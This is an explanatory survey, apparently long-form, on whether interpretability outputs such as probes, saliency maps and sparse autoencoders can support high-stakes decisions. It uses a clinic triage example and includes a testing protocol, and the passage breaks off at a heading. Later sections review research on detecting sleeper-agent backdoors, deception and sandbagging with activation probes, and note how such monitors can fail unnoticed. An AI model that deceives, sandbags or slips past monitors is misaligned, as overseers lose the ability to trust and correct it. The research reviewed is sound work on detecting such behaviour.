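# Interpretability outputs in high-stakes decisions: evidence for people or grounds for automatic action

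## What interpretability outputs are and what they can do in a decision

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies what happens inside a model between its input and its output. Most current AI systems are neural networks, large collections of numerical settings that a training procedure adjusts until the system performs well on examples. Developers choose the training procedure, but they do not write the rules that the finished model follows. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models do and what people understand of how they do it.

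An interpretability output is a reading of a model's internal workings that someone offers as information. It can be a number, a set of highlighted words, a named feature or a sentence in English. These outputs began as research instruments, and some are now used in commercial products, including Google's Gemini, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). Anyone who brings one into a hospital, a bank or an AI company has to decide whether it may inform an expert, prompt a second look, or trigger an action that no person checks.

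### Activations and the linear probe

A language model splits text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. It represents each token as a long list of numbers, which each of the model's layers recalculates in turn. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, on clinical cases. This model has 28 layers and 3,584 numbers per token at each layer, so a message of fifty tokens produces about five million activations. A single activation is hard to interpret because it often responds to several unrelated things, so most methods work with patterns across the whole list.

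A probe is a small classifier that developers train on a model's activations to detect one property. Suppose a clinic wants to detect messages that describe a medical emergency. Clinicians label a collection of past messages as emergencies or not. Developers run each message through the language model, save the activations from one layer (often near the middle) and average them over the tokens, so that each message becomes a single list of numbers, x. The simplest kind of probe, a linear probe, then computes

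score = w·x + b

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in x, and w·x is the sum of each number multiplied by its weight. The constant b shifts that sum up or down. Training adjusts w and b until the scores match the clinicians' labels as closely as possible, and leaves the language model unchanged.

The raw score can be any number, so the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), converts it to a number between 0 and 1. Suppose there are only three activations instead of thousands, with x = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (1.5, 0.5, −2) and b = 0.5. The products are 3, −0.5 and −1, so the score is 2, which the sigmoid converts to 0.88. The message sets off an alarm if the clinic has set its threshold at 0.8, but not if it has set it at 0.9. People choose this threshold, and the activations don't determine what it should be.

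A probe's score between 0 and 1 can be read as a probability only if it is calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten of the messages scoring near 0.9, for example, are emergencies. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) found that their probes were imperfectly calibrated. To pick out uncertain cases, they took those closest to the median score rather than those closest to 0.5. Probes are attractive mainly because they need little extra computation, since the language model has already computed the activations they use. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that probes need six orders of magnitude less computation than a separate language model used as a monitor, so an operator can score every message.

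### Other kinds of output

Input attribution, or saliency, marks the parts of an input that most influenced the model's output. One common technique calculates how much a tiny change to each word or pixel would alter the output. Others vary or remove parts of the input and record how the output changes. For example, a nurse might see the words "numb" and "left hand" highlighted in a patient's message. Barez and colleagues point out that the highlighting shows which inputs matter but not how the model uses them, and that different attribution methods can give substantially different answers for the same prediction.

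A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that researchers train to approximate a model's activations by combining patterns from a large dictionary. In symbols, h ≈ Dz, where h is the list of activations, D is the dictionary and z records how much of each pattern to use. Training favours an accurate reconstruction in which nearly all the entries of z are zero, so each h is built from only a handful of patterns, which researchers call features. A person or another language model looks at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and gives it a label such as "chest pain". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) repeats a warning from OpenAI researchers that the standard test of a label cannot distinguish one that describes what the feature does from one that describes something correlated with it, and that the second kind may fail when the data change.

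A concept bottleneck is a readable step built into the model. Its designers list the concepts in advance, train the model to estimate each one, and route the final prediction through those estimates. Steerling-8B, a language model from the company Guide Labs, has a bottleneck of 33,732 medical concepts. A user can inspect the estimate for, say, shortness of breath and overwrite it if it is wrong. The model loses some accuracy whenever the list omits something relevant. Newer designs recover the accuracy by letting extra information through the bottleneck, but users can't read that information.

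Verbal descriptions come from a language model that takes activations as input and produces text about them. In one approach, LatentQA, researchers train this model on activations paired with questions and answers, with the answers known from the text that produced the activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, developed at Anthropic, that does not need known answers. One model writes a description of an activation, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction, and the trained systems recovered 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations. The reward does not require the text to be true or even readable, and the descriptions are readable largely because of earlier training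 on summaries that another model wrote. They usually get the theme right but sometimes contain verifiably false details. In a clinic, for example, a description might correctly indicate a reaction to medication but name a drug the patient never mentioned.

Probes, concept bottlenecks and question-answering describers learn from labelled examples. Sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders learn from unlabelled activations, and attribution methods mostly calculate their result afresh for each prediction. A probe is trained on a question its builders chose, so anyone with a fresh set of labelled cases can count its mistakes, though errors in the labels can distort the count. It gives no warning of problems that nobody thought to label. A method that learns without labels can turn up something unexpected, but somebody has to decide which cases each feature or phrase should pick out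 before anyone can count its mistakes. Probes are therefore better suited to alarms, while features and descriptions suit an investigator who does not yet know what to look for.

### High stakes and the four roles

McKenzie and colleagues call an interaction high-stakes when a language model's actions or outputs could have substantial real-world consequences. This definition is reasonable for deciding what a detector should look for, but too coarse for deciding how far to trust the detector. European law is more specific. The AI Act treats risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, according to *Risk levels*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The EU AI Act's *Article 7*, which governs additions to the Act's list of high-risk uses, adds factors such as whether people can realistically opt out of the outcome, whether they are in a vulnerable position, and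 whether the outcome is easy to correct or reverse. These factors are taken from the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

A decision is high-stakes to the extent that the harm from an error is serious, can't be undone, and falls on someone who had no say in the arrangement. This definition leaves out the probability of an error because error rates measure it separately. Missed cases and false alarms can also differ sharply in their stakes. When a clinic misses a stroke, the patient suffers permanent damage, whereas a false alarm takes up a few minutes of a nurse's time, although enough false alarms will keep other patients waiting.

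Regulators of medical software rank products partly by what people do with the output. The FDA's *Global Approach to Software as a Medical Device* describes an international framework that distinguishes between software that informs clinical management, software that drives it, and software that treats or diagnoses. A similar ranking for interpretability outputs needs four roles, which one example can illustrate. A language model drafts replies to the questions patients text to a clinic, and a probe on the model's activations scores each message for signs of an emergency. A patient writes that she has been dizzy since starting a new pill and that her left hand has gone numb. The probe scores her message 0.88.

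In its mildest role, the score is evidence that a person weighs. A nurse reads every message regardless of its score and sees 0.88 beside this one. A wrong score harms the patient only if it changes the nurse's judgment, for instance if she discounts a symptom because the score is low.

The score can instead trigger human review. The nurse must open any message above the threshold within ten minutes, and the rest wait until the evening. She still decides what to do about each message she opens, but the threshold determines which ones she opens in time.

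The clinic could also attach an automatic action that someone can undo. Above the threshold, the software withholds the drafted reply and tells the patient that a nurse will call. The hold takes effect without anyone's approval, and the nurse can lift it. How reversible this is depends on staffing, because if nobody reviews the hold until morning, lifting it can't undo the patient's overnight wait.

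Lastly, the software can take a final action, such as sending an ambulance, or sending the drafted advice and closing the message without anyone having read it. The second case is easy to overlook because it happens when the probe raises no alarm. A clinic may describe its probe as only a trigger for review, but if nobody reads messages with low scores, the probe is part of the final decision for patients below the threshold. Its role therefore has to be settled separately for scores above and below the threshold.

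### Counting the errors

Suppose the clinic tests its probe on 1,000 past messages, of which physicians judge 80 to be emergencies. The counts are invented.

| | Emergency | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 64 | 46 | 110 |
| No alarm | 16 | 874 | 890 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

The detection rate, which medical papers call sensitivity, is the share of real problems that the alarm catches. Here it is 64 of 80, or 80 percent. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that set off the alarm, here 46 of 920, or 5 percent. The share of alarms that are real is 64 of 110 here, but it also depends on how common emergencies are, so the two rates alone don't determine it. If only 8 messages in 1,000 were emergencies, the same rates would produce about 6 real alarms and 50 false ones.

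Lowering the threshold raises both rates, and raising it lowers both. Researchers often want a summary that does not depend on the threshold, and the usual choice is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen problem case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes it as

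AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

where S⁺ is the score of a problem case and S⁻ that of a harmless one, so that ties count half. If two emergencies score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless messages score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the emergency has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

A probe with a high AUROC can still make a poor alarm, because AUROC averages over all pairs while an alarm works at one threshold. One of McKenzie and colleagues' probes had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on development data. On test data, their best probe caught 43 percent of the high-stakes messages when the false-alarm rate was held to 1 percent. In the invented clinic, those rates would mean about 9 false alarms and 46 missed emergencies. McKenzie and colleagues concluded that such a probe could not stand alone where false alarms directly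 affect users, but could serve as a first filter where an alarm only leads to further analysis.

The rates a clinic needs thus depend on how it plans to use the tool. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, set different requirements for two uses. They tested classifiers and language models, but no probes, on 2,000 real messages from patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. Physicians found a hazard in 165 of the messages. For triage without a physician, they required a detection rate of at least 80 percent and a false-alarm rate of at most 20 percent, and no tool or combination met both. For use where clinicians review every flagged message, they required only the detection rate, and two configurations passed. However, one of the two flagged 729 of every 1,000 messages to catch 85.5 percent of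 the hazards, which saves the reviewers little reading.

### Three separate questions

Discussions of interpretability often conflate three questions: whether the output is true of the model, whether it predicts failure, and whether acting on it improves results. Error rates address only one of these questions, and a good answer to one does not answer the others.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an output describes what the model actually computes. A probe can predict well and still have low faithfulness. It may detect something that merely accompanies emergencies in the training messages, such as a frightened tone. Even when the activations do contain the information, Barez and colleagues note that later layers may never use it. An accurate probe therefore shows that someone can extract a property from the activations, but not that the model relies on it.

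The clinic's probe detects patients' emergencies, which is different from predicting when the model will fail by treating an emergency as routine in its drafted reply. In the clinical experiment by Basu and colleagues, a probe on Qwen 2.5 7B separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUROC of 0.98, while the model's own answers caught 45 percent of the hazards. To predict the model's failures, the clinic would have to compare the probe's score with the draft and look for messages with a high score and a reassuring reply.

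Whether acting on a score helps depends on the action as well as the score. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a language model as a critic to predict which of an AI agent's attempts at a task would fail, and it did so with an AUROC of 0.94. But when its warnings interrupted the agents, one agent's success rate on a question-answering test fell from 64 to 38 percent, because the interruptions derailed more attempts than they rescued. On a simulated household test, where another agent failed more than nine times in ten, the warnings raised success by 2.8 percentage points, because there were few successful attempts to disrupt. The critic read the agents' steps rather than their activations, but the lesson also applies to probes.

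These questions matter more for some of the four roles than for others. An investigator who wants to know why a model misbehaved needs a faithful explanation, since a plausible but false one would mislead the investigation. A trigger for review need not be faithful if it predicts well enough to justify the reviewers' time. Barez and colleagues accept probes for early detection and triage on these terms, but reject them as a basis for judging that a model is safe. Once an action runs automatically, its operator needs outcomes from comparable cases with the action switched on and off. If the action cannot be undone, the operator needs to know more than whether outcomes improve on average, because the action may help some patients and harm others.

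## Testing whether the output is true of the model and predicts its failures

An interpretability output can look informative for reasons that have little to do with the model. A probe may have memorised its training examples, or a saliency map may trace the outlines in a picture regardless of what the model has learned. Researchers have devised a test for each problem. It makes sense to start with the tests that take little work, because they can rule out an output before anyone has to alter a running model.

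### Control tasks and randomised weights

A probe learns from examples, so its accuracy may reflect its own capacity to learn rather than anything in the activations. Hewitt and Liang devised a check for this in 2019, the control task. They gave every word a random label, which the word kept wherever it appeared, and trained a probe to predict the labels. Since the labels mean nothing, the probe can succeed only by memorising them. Barez and colleagues give the comparison that follows from this:

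selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

In a hypothetical example, a linear probe scores 90 percent on the real labels and 55 percent on random labels, while a larger probe with several layers scores 93 and 88. The larger probe is more accurate, but its selectivity is only 5 points, compared with 35 for the linear probe, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about the language model. Barez and colleagues recommend simple probes for this reason, along with a baseline probe trained on random activations. They cite a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues that a complex enough mapping can match even an untrained network to any account of its computation that a researcher proposes.

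The control task cannot show whether a probe responds to emergencies or to a frightened tone, because random labels are unrelated to both. To find out, a clinic needs test messages whose tone doesn't match their urgency, such as a calm description of a stroke and a panicked question about parking.

Saliency maps need another kind of check. In the best-known one, from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, and recomputed the maps. Randomizing the weights erases what the network learned, so a map that explains learned behaviour should change. Maps from one popular method, Guided Backprop, hardly changed when the later layers were random. The check is only a minimum standard, because a map can depend on the weights and still mark inputs that did not affect the answer.

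### Information that is present but unused

Each layer of a language model processes activations through its own weights, which can leave some of the information in them unused. For example, a model might have two activations, a for whether a patient reports numbness and b for whether she wrote at night. If every later layer computes 1·a + 0·b, then b has no effect on the output, but a probe with weights (0, 1) would still recover it perfectly. Barez and colleagues mention leftovers from earlier processing as one source of such unused information. In a real model the weights are rarely exactly zero, so how much a layer uses an activation is a matter of degree.

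Amnesic probing tests for use by deleting the information and watching the model's behaviour. Given a probe with weights w, the method replaces the activations x with

x̃ = x − (w·x / ‖w‖²) w

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. This subtracts the part of x to which the probe responds. The example in the previous section had x = (2, −1, 0.5) and w = (1.5, 0.5, −2), so w·x is 1.5 and ‖w‖² is 6.5. Subtracting 1.5/6.5 of w leaves about (1.65, −1.12, 0.96). The products now cancel, and the probe's score falls from 2 to the constant b, 0.5, as it would for any other message. The clinic can then compare the replies that the model drafts with and without the deletion.

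If deletion makes the replies to emergencies worse and deleting a random direction does not, the model was relying on the information. If nothing changes, the conclusion is weaker, because the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere. Deletion can also leave traces of the information or damage neighbouring concepts. Activation patching instead copies the relevant part of the activations from an emergency message into a run on a harmless one. If the reply turns urgent, that part is enough to produce the behaviour. Barez and colleagues report that the circuits researchers find (connected sets of components that carry out a behaviour) typically explain 60 to 80 percent of the variation in that behaviour.

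Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, added directions to the activations instead of deleting them, which researchers call steering. They worked with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and computed directions in two ways. One was the weight list of a trained linear probe. The other was the average activation for texts with a property minus the average for texts without it. To measure the effect, they showed the model a conversation that lacked the property, asked whether the property was present, and recorded PD, the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no". The effect of steering is

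effect = (PD steered − PD without) / (PD with − PD without)

where "without" and "with" refer to unsteered conversations that lack or have the property. A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model now answers as it does for conversations that really have the property.

On real conversations that another model had labelled as high-stakes or not, the trained probe was a slightly better detector than the difference of averages, with an AUROC of 0.77 against 0.74. But at the greatest steering strength tested, the difference of averages had an effect of 1.34, and the probe's weights only 0.32. The direction that best detects a property is not always the one that most affects the rest of the model. For sycophancy, agreeing with a user's false belief, the pattern reversed, perhaps because of how the data were constructed. Even the stronger direction hardly altered what the model wrote.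 A language model that graded the replies from 1 to 10 for the property gave an average of 2.4 with steering and 1.7 without. Bajwa and Poesio did not check this grader against human raters, but the mismatch is large enough to matter. Testing whether a feature controls the model's behaviour requires measuring that behaviour, because the model's answers to questions about a conversation can change without a matching change in how it behaves.

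Interventions have weaknesses too. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that altering one feature often affects several behaviours, that the same alteration can work on one input and fail on a similar one, and that several features may appear to control the same behaviour. They cite a feature for refusing requests that researchers had found in text formatted as chats, but that failed to generalise when the same model processed ordinary web text. They want interpretability claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and this feature would not have met the requirement to be predictive.

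### Random seeds, five dimensions and false confidence

Training starts from random numbers, fixed by a setting called the seed. If sparse autoencoders trained with different seeds produce different features, a label such as "chest pain" may describe one training run more than it describes the model. Barez and colleagues measure this by training K times and averaging the similarity between every two results:

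seed stability = 1/(K(K−1)) · Σ Align(Fᵢ, Fⱼ), summed over all i ≠ j

Here Fᵢ is the set of features found with seed i. To compute Align for two autoencoders, researchers pair the features of one with those of the other, one to one, to maximize total similarity. Repeating the training reveals results that are accidents of a particular run, but it can't reveal an error that all the runs share. For example, ten probes trained on the same mislabelled messages will agree with each other.

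Barez and colleagues group these tests into five dimensions and argue that a strong method should do well on all of them. The clinic examples in the table are illustrations.

| Dimension | Question | What a clinic could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do importance scores match the effects of real interventions? | Correlation between a component's score and the change in the reply when someone removes the component |
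| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the identified parts explain? | Share of emergency messages for which removing them changes the reply |
| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that should not matter? | Agreement across seeds, settings and paraphrases of a message |
| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific? | Whether removal weakens urgent replies and leaves routine ones alone |
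| Human interpretability | Do people understand the model better with the explanation? | Accuracy of people who predict the reply with the explanation, minus accuracy without it |

They concede that pass marks on these measures lack a theoretical basis and that the full set may take too many resources for large studies. An alarm could do without some of the measures. For example, a clinic that only wants to know which messages to open first needs stability far more than an explanation nurses can follow.

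Good results can create false confidence. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30 percent of a model's computation, finds no circuit for deception, and reports that none exists, although one could lie in the other 70 percent. They advise researchers to state what they examined, for instance that they found no such circuit among the components with the top 10 percent of attribution scores. Even specialists' careful analyses of tiny networks can be incomplete. In 2023 Chughtai and colleagues explained how small networks learn the algebra of group operations. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that the explanation was incomplete and offered another, and in 2025 Wu and colleagues showed that both were incomplete. In deployment, a monitor that has stopped tracking its concept raises no error, so its operator may mistake the lack of alerts for safety.

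### Planted flaws

None of the five dimensions directly measures whether an output predicts the model's failures. To measure that, researchers need failures whose cause they know. They can create such failures by planting a flaw in a model, then test whether an interpretability method exposes the flaw.

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) did this with image classifiers for hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. One classifier had to sort hand X-rays by bone age. The researchers pasted a hospital tag onto the training images of children before puberty, so that the tag indicated the correct category. Other versions used stripes or a blurred background as the signal. To check that a model relied on a signal, the researchers added it to images that the model had assigned to other categories. They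 called a model flawed if more than 85 percent of these images switched to the category associated with the signal, and normal if, for each signal, fewer than 10 percent switched.

They compared saliency maps by visual similarity, counting 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. On tagged X-rays, the flawed model's maps highlighted the tag. Their similarity to an ideal map that highlights only the tag was 0.65 to 0.67 for three methods and 0.81 for Guided Backprop. But maps from the normal model, which ignored the tag, also resembled the ideal map, with similarities of 0.46 to 0.61. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it.

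An investigator who does not suspect the tag has no reason to choose tagged images, so Adebayo and colleagues also compared the two models' maps on clean ones. Guided Backprop gave similar maps for both models, with a similarity of 0.75, which is consistent with its poor result in the randomised-weight check. For the other methods the similarity was only 0.35 to 0.39, so the flaw did affect their maps. Adebayo and colleagues still concluded that the methods could not reveal an unknown flaw. That seems right in practice, because an investigator usually has one model and no version without the flaw to compare it with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) used a different measure and concluded that some explanations may reveal unknown spurious correlations, so the answer depends partly on what counts as detection.

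A method called TCAV estimates how strongly a prediction depends on a concept the user names. It detected the tag and the stripes when the user tested for them and was less prone to false alarms than the maps, but it struggled with the blur even when the user knew to look for it. When Adebayo and colleagues gave the explanations to 200 people, those who had not been warned of possible flaws did not conclusively reject the flawed models with any of the methods. The experiments support using explanations to check for a suspected flaw, but give little support for relying on them to reveal one that nobody suspects.

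Probes have done far better on some planted flaws in language models. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the input. The researchers computed a direction in the model's activations from a few generic exchanges in which an assistant answers yes or no when asked whether it is doing something dangerous. They used no examples of the trigger or the bad behaviour, yet the direction separated triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUROC above 0.99. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggested that the trigger changes the activations so much that many directions would separate the two groups. A flaw that arises in ordinary training may not change the activations as much.

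### Forecasting behaviour on unseen data

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) set a harder test by asking whether a model's internals on familiar data could forecast its behavior on a new kind of data. They trained 270 small networks to classify strings of parentheses, using training data on which two rules always gave the same answer. The counting rule accepts a string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The nesting rule also requires every closing parenthesis to match an earlier opening one. The training data contained no strings like "())(", which pass the counting rule but fail the nesting rule.

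All the networks reached at least 99 percent accuracy on familiar strings, but on new strings some followed the nesting rule, others followed the counting rule, and a few judged a string by its first symbol. Those few did not use this shortcut on familiar strings, so ordinary testing could not have revealed it.

The forecast came from attention heads, components that control how much a network draws on each position in its input. Networks with heads that tracked where the nesting of a familiar string broke down usually applied the nesting rule to the new strings. But when Li and colleagues disabled the heads, they found that some types had been suppressing the rule, so the pattern predicted the behaviour without causing it.

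The result supports using such a pattern as a warning sign, but the researchers could check the association on hundreds of small networks, and they already knew how each one handled the new strings. The owner of a single large model has no comparable set of networks to learn from.

### Deception probes on familiar and unfamiliar data

A probe for deception has to work on lies unlike those in its training data, and its scores vary much more on those lies. Bajwa and Poesio trained theirs on 306 true statements. They put each statement, cut off before its end, after an instruction to be honest and again after an instruction to be deceptive, so that only the instruction differed. They also trained probes for high-stakes situations and for sycophancy. The table gives the best AUROC among their five probe designs for each kind of data.

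| Property | Familiar data | Unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 1.000 | 0.992 where only the background information differed; 0.706 where the answers differed |
| High stakes | 0.996 | 0.774 on real conversations |
| Sycophancy | 0.976 | 0.879 on arithmetic |

The scores fell least where the new data kept the format of the training data, as the two deception scores show most clearly. In the easier set, an honest and a deceptive example had the same answer, as in training. In the harder set, Roleplaying, the model played characters with a reason to lie, and the honest and deceptive answers differed. The sycophancy result also deserves some caution, because Bajwa and Poesio did not check whether their probes were merely detecting replies that echo the user.

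Larger models may give better results. Bajwa and Poesio note that a 2025 probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, a safety organisation, scored 0.964 on Roleplaying with a model of 70 billion parameters, almost nine times as large as the one they used. They consider model size the most plausible reason for the difference in scores, but they did not test their own method on a larger model.

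Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, investigated why the scores fall. They trained a probe on Roleplaying with the same 8-billion-parameter model and tested it on three other sets. Two used a scenario in which an AI trader has used inside information and must account for the trade, and the third used sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. The AUROCs were 0.874 and 0.706 for insider trading and 0.606 for sandbagging. Probes trained directly on each of these sets reached 0.87 to 0.95. The activations therefore contained the information needed to detect deception, but the direction learned from Roleplaying did not carry over to the other sets.

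Their remedy was to restrict the probe to a few principal components, the directions along which the training activations vary most. Using labelled examples from the new set, they found 8 to 15 components on which a probe trained only on Roleplaying performed nearly as well as one trained on the new data. The restricted probe reached 0.929 on the harder insider-trading set and 0.832 on sandbagging. In deployment, though, an operator lacks labelled examples of the new kind of deception, so Yoo and Skapars also tried a method that doesn't need them. A language model described each component from the texts that activated it most and least, and rated how well the component would generalise. Choosing components this way raised the score to 0.881 on insider trading, a real gain, and to 0.662 on sandbagging, a small one. The test sets were also cleaner than real data would be, since Yoo and Skapars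 had removed all responses that were neither clearly honest nor clearly deceptive.

Probes that detect false statements have shown similar weaknesses. These probes are closely related to detectors for hallucination (the confident invention of facts). Bajwa and Poesio cite work by Levinstein and Herrmann in which such probes failed to generalise even to negated sentences. Hallucinations are easier to label than deception, because a checker can compare a statement with the facts without having to work out what the model intended.

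### Why deception detectors are hard to evaluate

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack the examples they would need to validate a deception detector. They are concerned with strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief because of what the belief will achieve, as a poker player does when bluffing. A stick insect misleads predators just by how it looks, and a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens doors. The same doubt applies to the sleeper agents, since a model trained to misbehave at a trigger may be carrying out a reflex. If so, a probe that detects them with an AUROC above 0.99 has not been tested on strategic deception.

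Many test sets also rely on roleplay. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a prompt that cast it as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president. Its reply described its own posture and facial expression, as a piece of fiction would. When they asked several models whether prompts from this test set resembled real use, most rated them much less plausible than prompts from actual users. The insider-trading scenario in Yoo and Skapars' tests also assigns the model a persona. Writing a lie for a fictional character doesn't deceive anyone, so a detector of real deceptive intent might be correct not to flag it.

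Another difficulty is that a prompt can change what a model treats as true. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to get it to stop claiming to be Qwen. A researcher who knows the model is Gemini would label this a lie, but within that conversation it may be closer to an honest mistake.

One workaround is to label transcripts using the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. A transcript is a safe positive example if this reasoning includes a plan to deceive. But this method labels all unwritten deception as honest, so the resulting test can't show whether a detector picks up deception or only talk about deception. Smith and colleagues prefer to vary the scenario and check whether the model's behaviour follows its apparent beliefs, which takes careful work on every example.

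They accept that a probe trained on roleplayed lies might also detect strategic ones. The scores so far don't show whether it does. For someone choosing a tool, an AUROC of 0.96 for deception is weaker evidence than the same score for high-stakes messages, because people can read a message and agree on whether the stakes are high.

### Scoring well by recognising hard tasks

Labels are clearer when an AI agent writes software, because tests of the finished program show whether it works. Even so, a failure predictor can score high without learning anything about the individual run. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two programming tasks that the same agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved the first task nine times and the second once. A predictor that never looks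 at a run could give each one its task's failure rate, 0.1 for the first task and 0.9 for the second.

Pairing each of the ten failures with each of the ten successes gives 100 pairs. Of these, 81 combine a failure on the hard task with a success on the easy one, and the predictor ranks them correctly. One pair combines the only failure on the easy task with the only success on the hard one, and the predictor ranks it incorrectly. The other 18 pairs are within a single task and are ties, each worth half a point. The AUROC is (81 + 9)/100, or 0.90, overall and 0.50 within each task.

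In general, if w is the share of pairs in which both runs belong to the same task and the same model, then

AUROC pooled = w · AUROC within + (1 − w) · AUROC between

In the example, w is 0.18. In large benchmarks it is close to zero, and it was below 0.0007 across the main collections that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied. On such benchmarks, a pooled AUROC therefore gives almost no information about whether a predictor can distinguish failing runs from successful runs of the same task. On 80,036 runs of a coding agent, a predictor that used only past failure rates scored 0.945 pooled and 0.500 within tasks. A predictor that used the first five turns of each run scored 0.686 pooled and 0.543 within tasks.

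The researchers also trained linear probes to predict the outcomes of runs in which two open models attempted 500 programming tasks ten times each. The probes used activations from the first one to ten turns. Their average AUROC within tasks was 0.509 for one model and 0.513 for the other, where chance is 0.5. The method itself worked, since it scored 1.000 when given a feature that encoded the outcome. The researchers could also tell almost perfectly from the activations which software project the agent was working on. For one model, a baseline that used only the length of the run so far beat the best probe when runs from all tasks were pooled, but it was also at chance within tasks. That model's data rule out a within-task AUROC above about 0.55, but not a weaker signal.

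Prediction improved as runs went on. In a fixed group of runs that all lasted at least ten turns, the within-task AUROC of a predictor that read the agent's steps rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. Prediction was also better for weaker agents. Across 17 models, the within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. This pattern is discouraging for monitoring the best models, although the models differed in more than ability. In replays of recorded runs from one model, stopping doubtful runs early was worthwhile only when the within-task AUROC reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93.

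The AUROC of Vasudev and colleagues' critic was also pooled. Its warnings could do harm, which may be partly because the critic was recognising hard tasks, and an agent gains little from being interrupted because its task is hard. A clinic could have the same problem. If the model often mishandles chest pain and rarely mishandles prescription renewals, a probe that recognises the topic will seem to predict failures. The probe would help the clinic decide which topics to send straight to a nurse, but it would not identify which drafts about chest pain are bad.

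### A protocol for a fair prediction test

The following steps would let a clinic, or anyone else, find out whether an output predicts a model's failures.

1. Before looking at any scores, define what counts as a failure and the moment at which the decision needs the score.
2. Have people label the outcomes without seeing the scores. Keep the ambiguous cases, and report results with and without them.
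3. Test on material from a different source and in a different format from the training data, as close as possible to actual use. Include inputs of realistic length, because probes can lose accuracy on long ones.
4. Run the model several times on each case. Report the pooled AUROC, the AUROC within cases and the share of pairs that come from the same case. If hardly any cases have both good and bad runs, the test can't measure prediction within cases.
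5. Use only information that exists at the moment of decision. In one comparison by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, a published monitor scored 0.63 when they tested it a quarter of the way through each run, and 0.57 at a fixed turn. Nobody knows where a quarter of the way is until the run has ended, and the final length alone scored 0.61.
6. Compare the output with cheap rivals, including the length of the input, the past failure rate for that kind of case, and a classifier that reads only the text. Shuffle the labels as a further check, which should bring the score down to chance.
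7. Ask a colleague to plant a flaw in one copy of the model without telling the investigators what it is, and give them an unflawed copy as well, so that false alarms count against the method.
8. Repeat the training with several seeds and samples of data. Calculate the margin of error by resampling whole cases, because runs of the same case are not independent.
9. Set aside some labelled cases that play no part in any of these steps, for choosing the alarm threshold later.

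## Giving the output to an expert who decides

The output of a probe that passes these tests still has to reach somebody who can use it. In the mildest of the four roles, the clinic's nurse reads the patient's message, sees the probe's score of 0.88 beside it and decides for herself. The score improves care only if it changes her decisions for the better more often than for the worse, and giving her the final say doesn't guarantee that.

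Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, argue that researchers should judge interpretability work by effects of this kind. They call work actionable if its findings lead people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, in pursuit of a goal outside interpretability. They rate such work on concreteness (how exactly it specifies the action) and validation (how good the evidence is that the action helps). At a 2025 workshop on the subject, 21.8 percent of submitted papers were judged insufficiently actionable by at least one reviewer. David Bau has defended curiosity-driven research on the grounds that nobody can yet tell which techniques will prove useful. Orgad and colleagues accept this and don't ask every paper to demonstrate a use. Bau's argument is a good defence of basic research, but it does not help someone who is about to show a score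 to a nurse.

Their definition requires researchers to compare what people decide with and without the output, to identify the decisions people would not otherwise have made.

### The trial that answers the question

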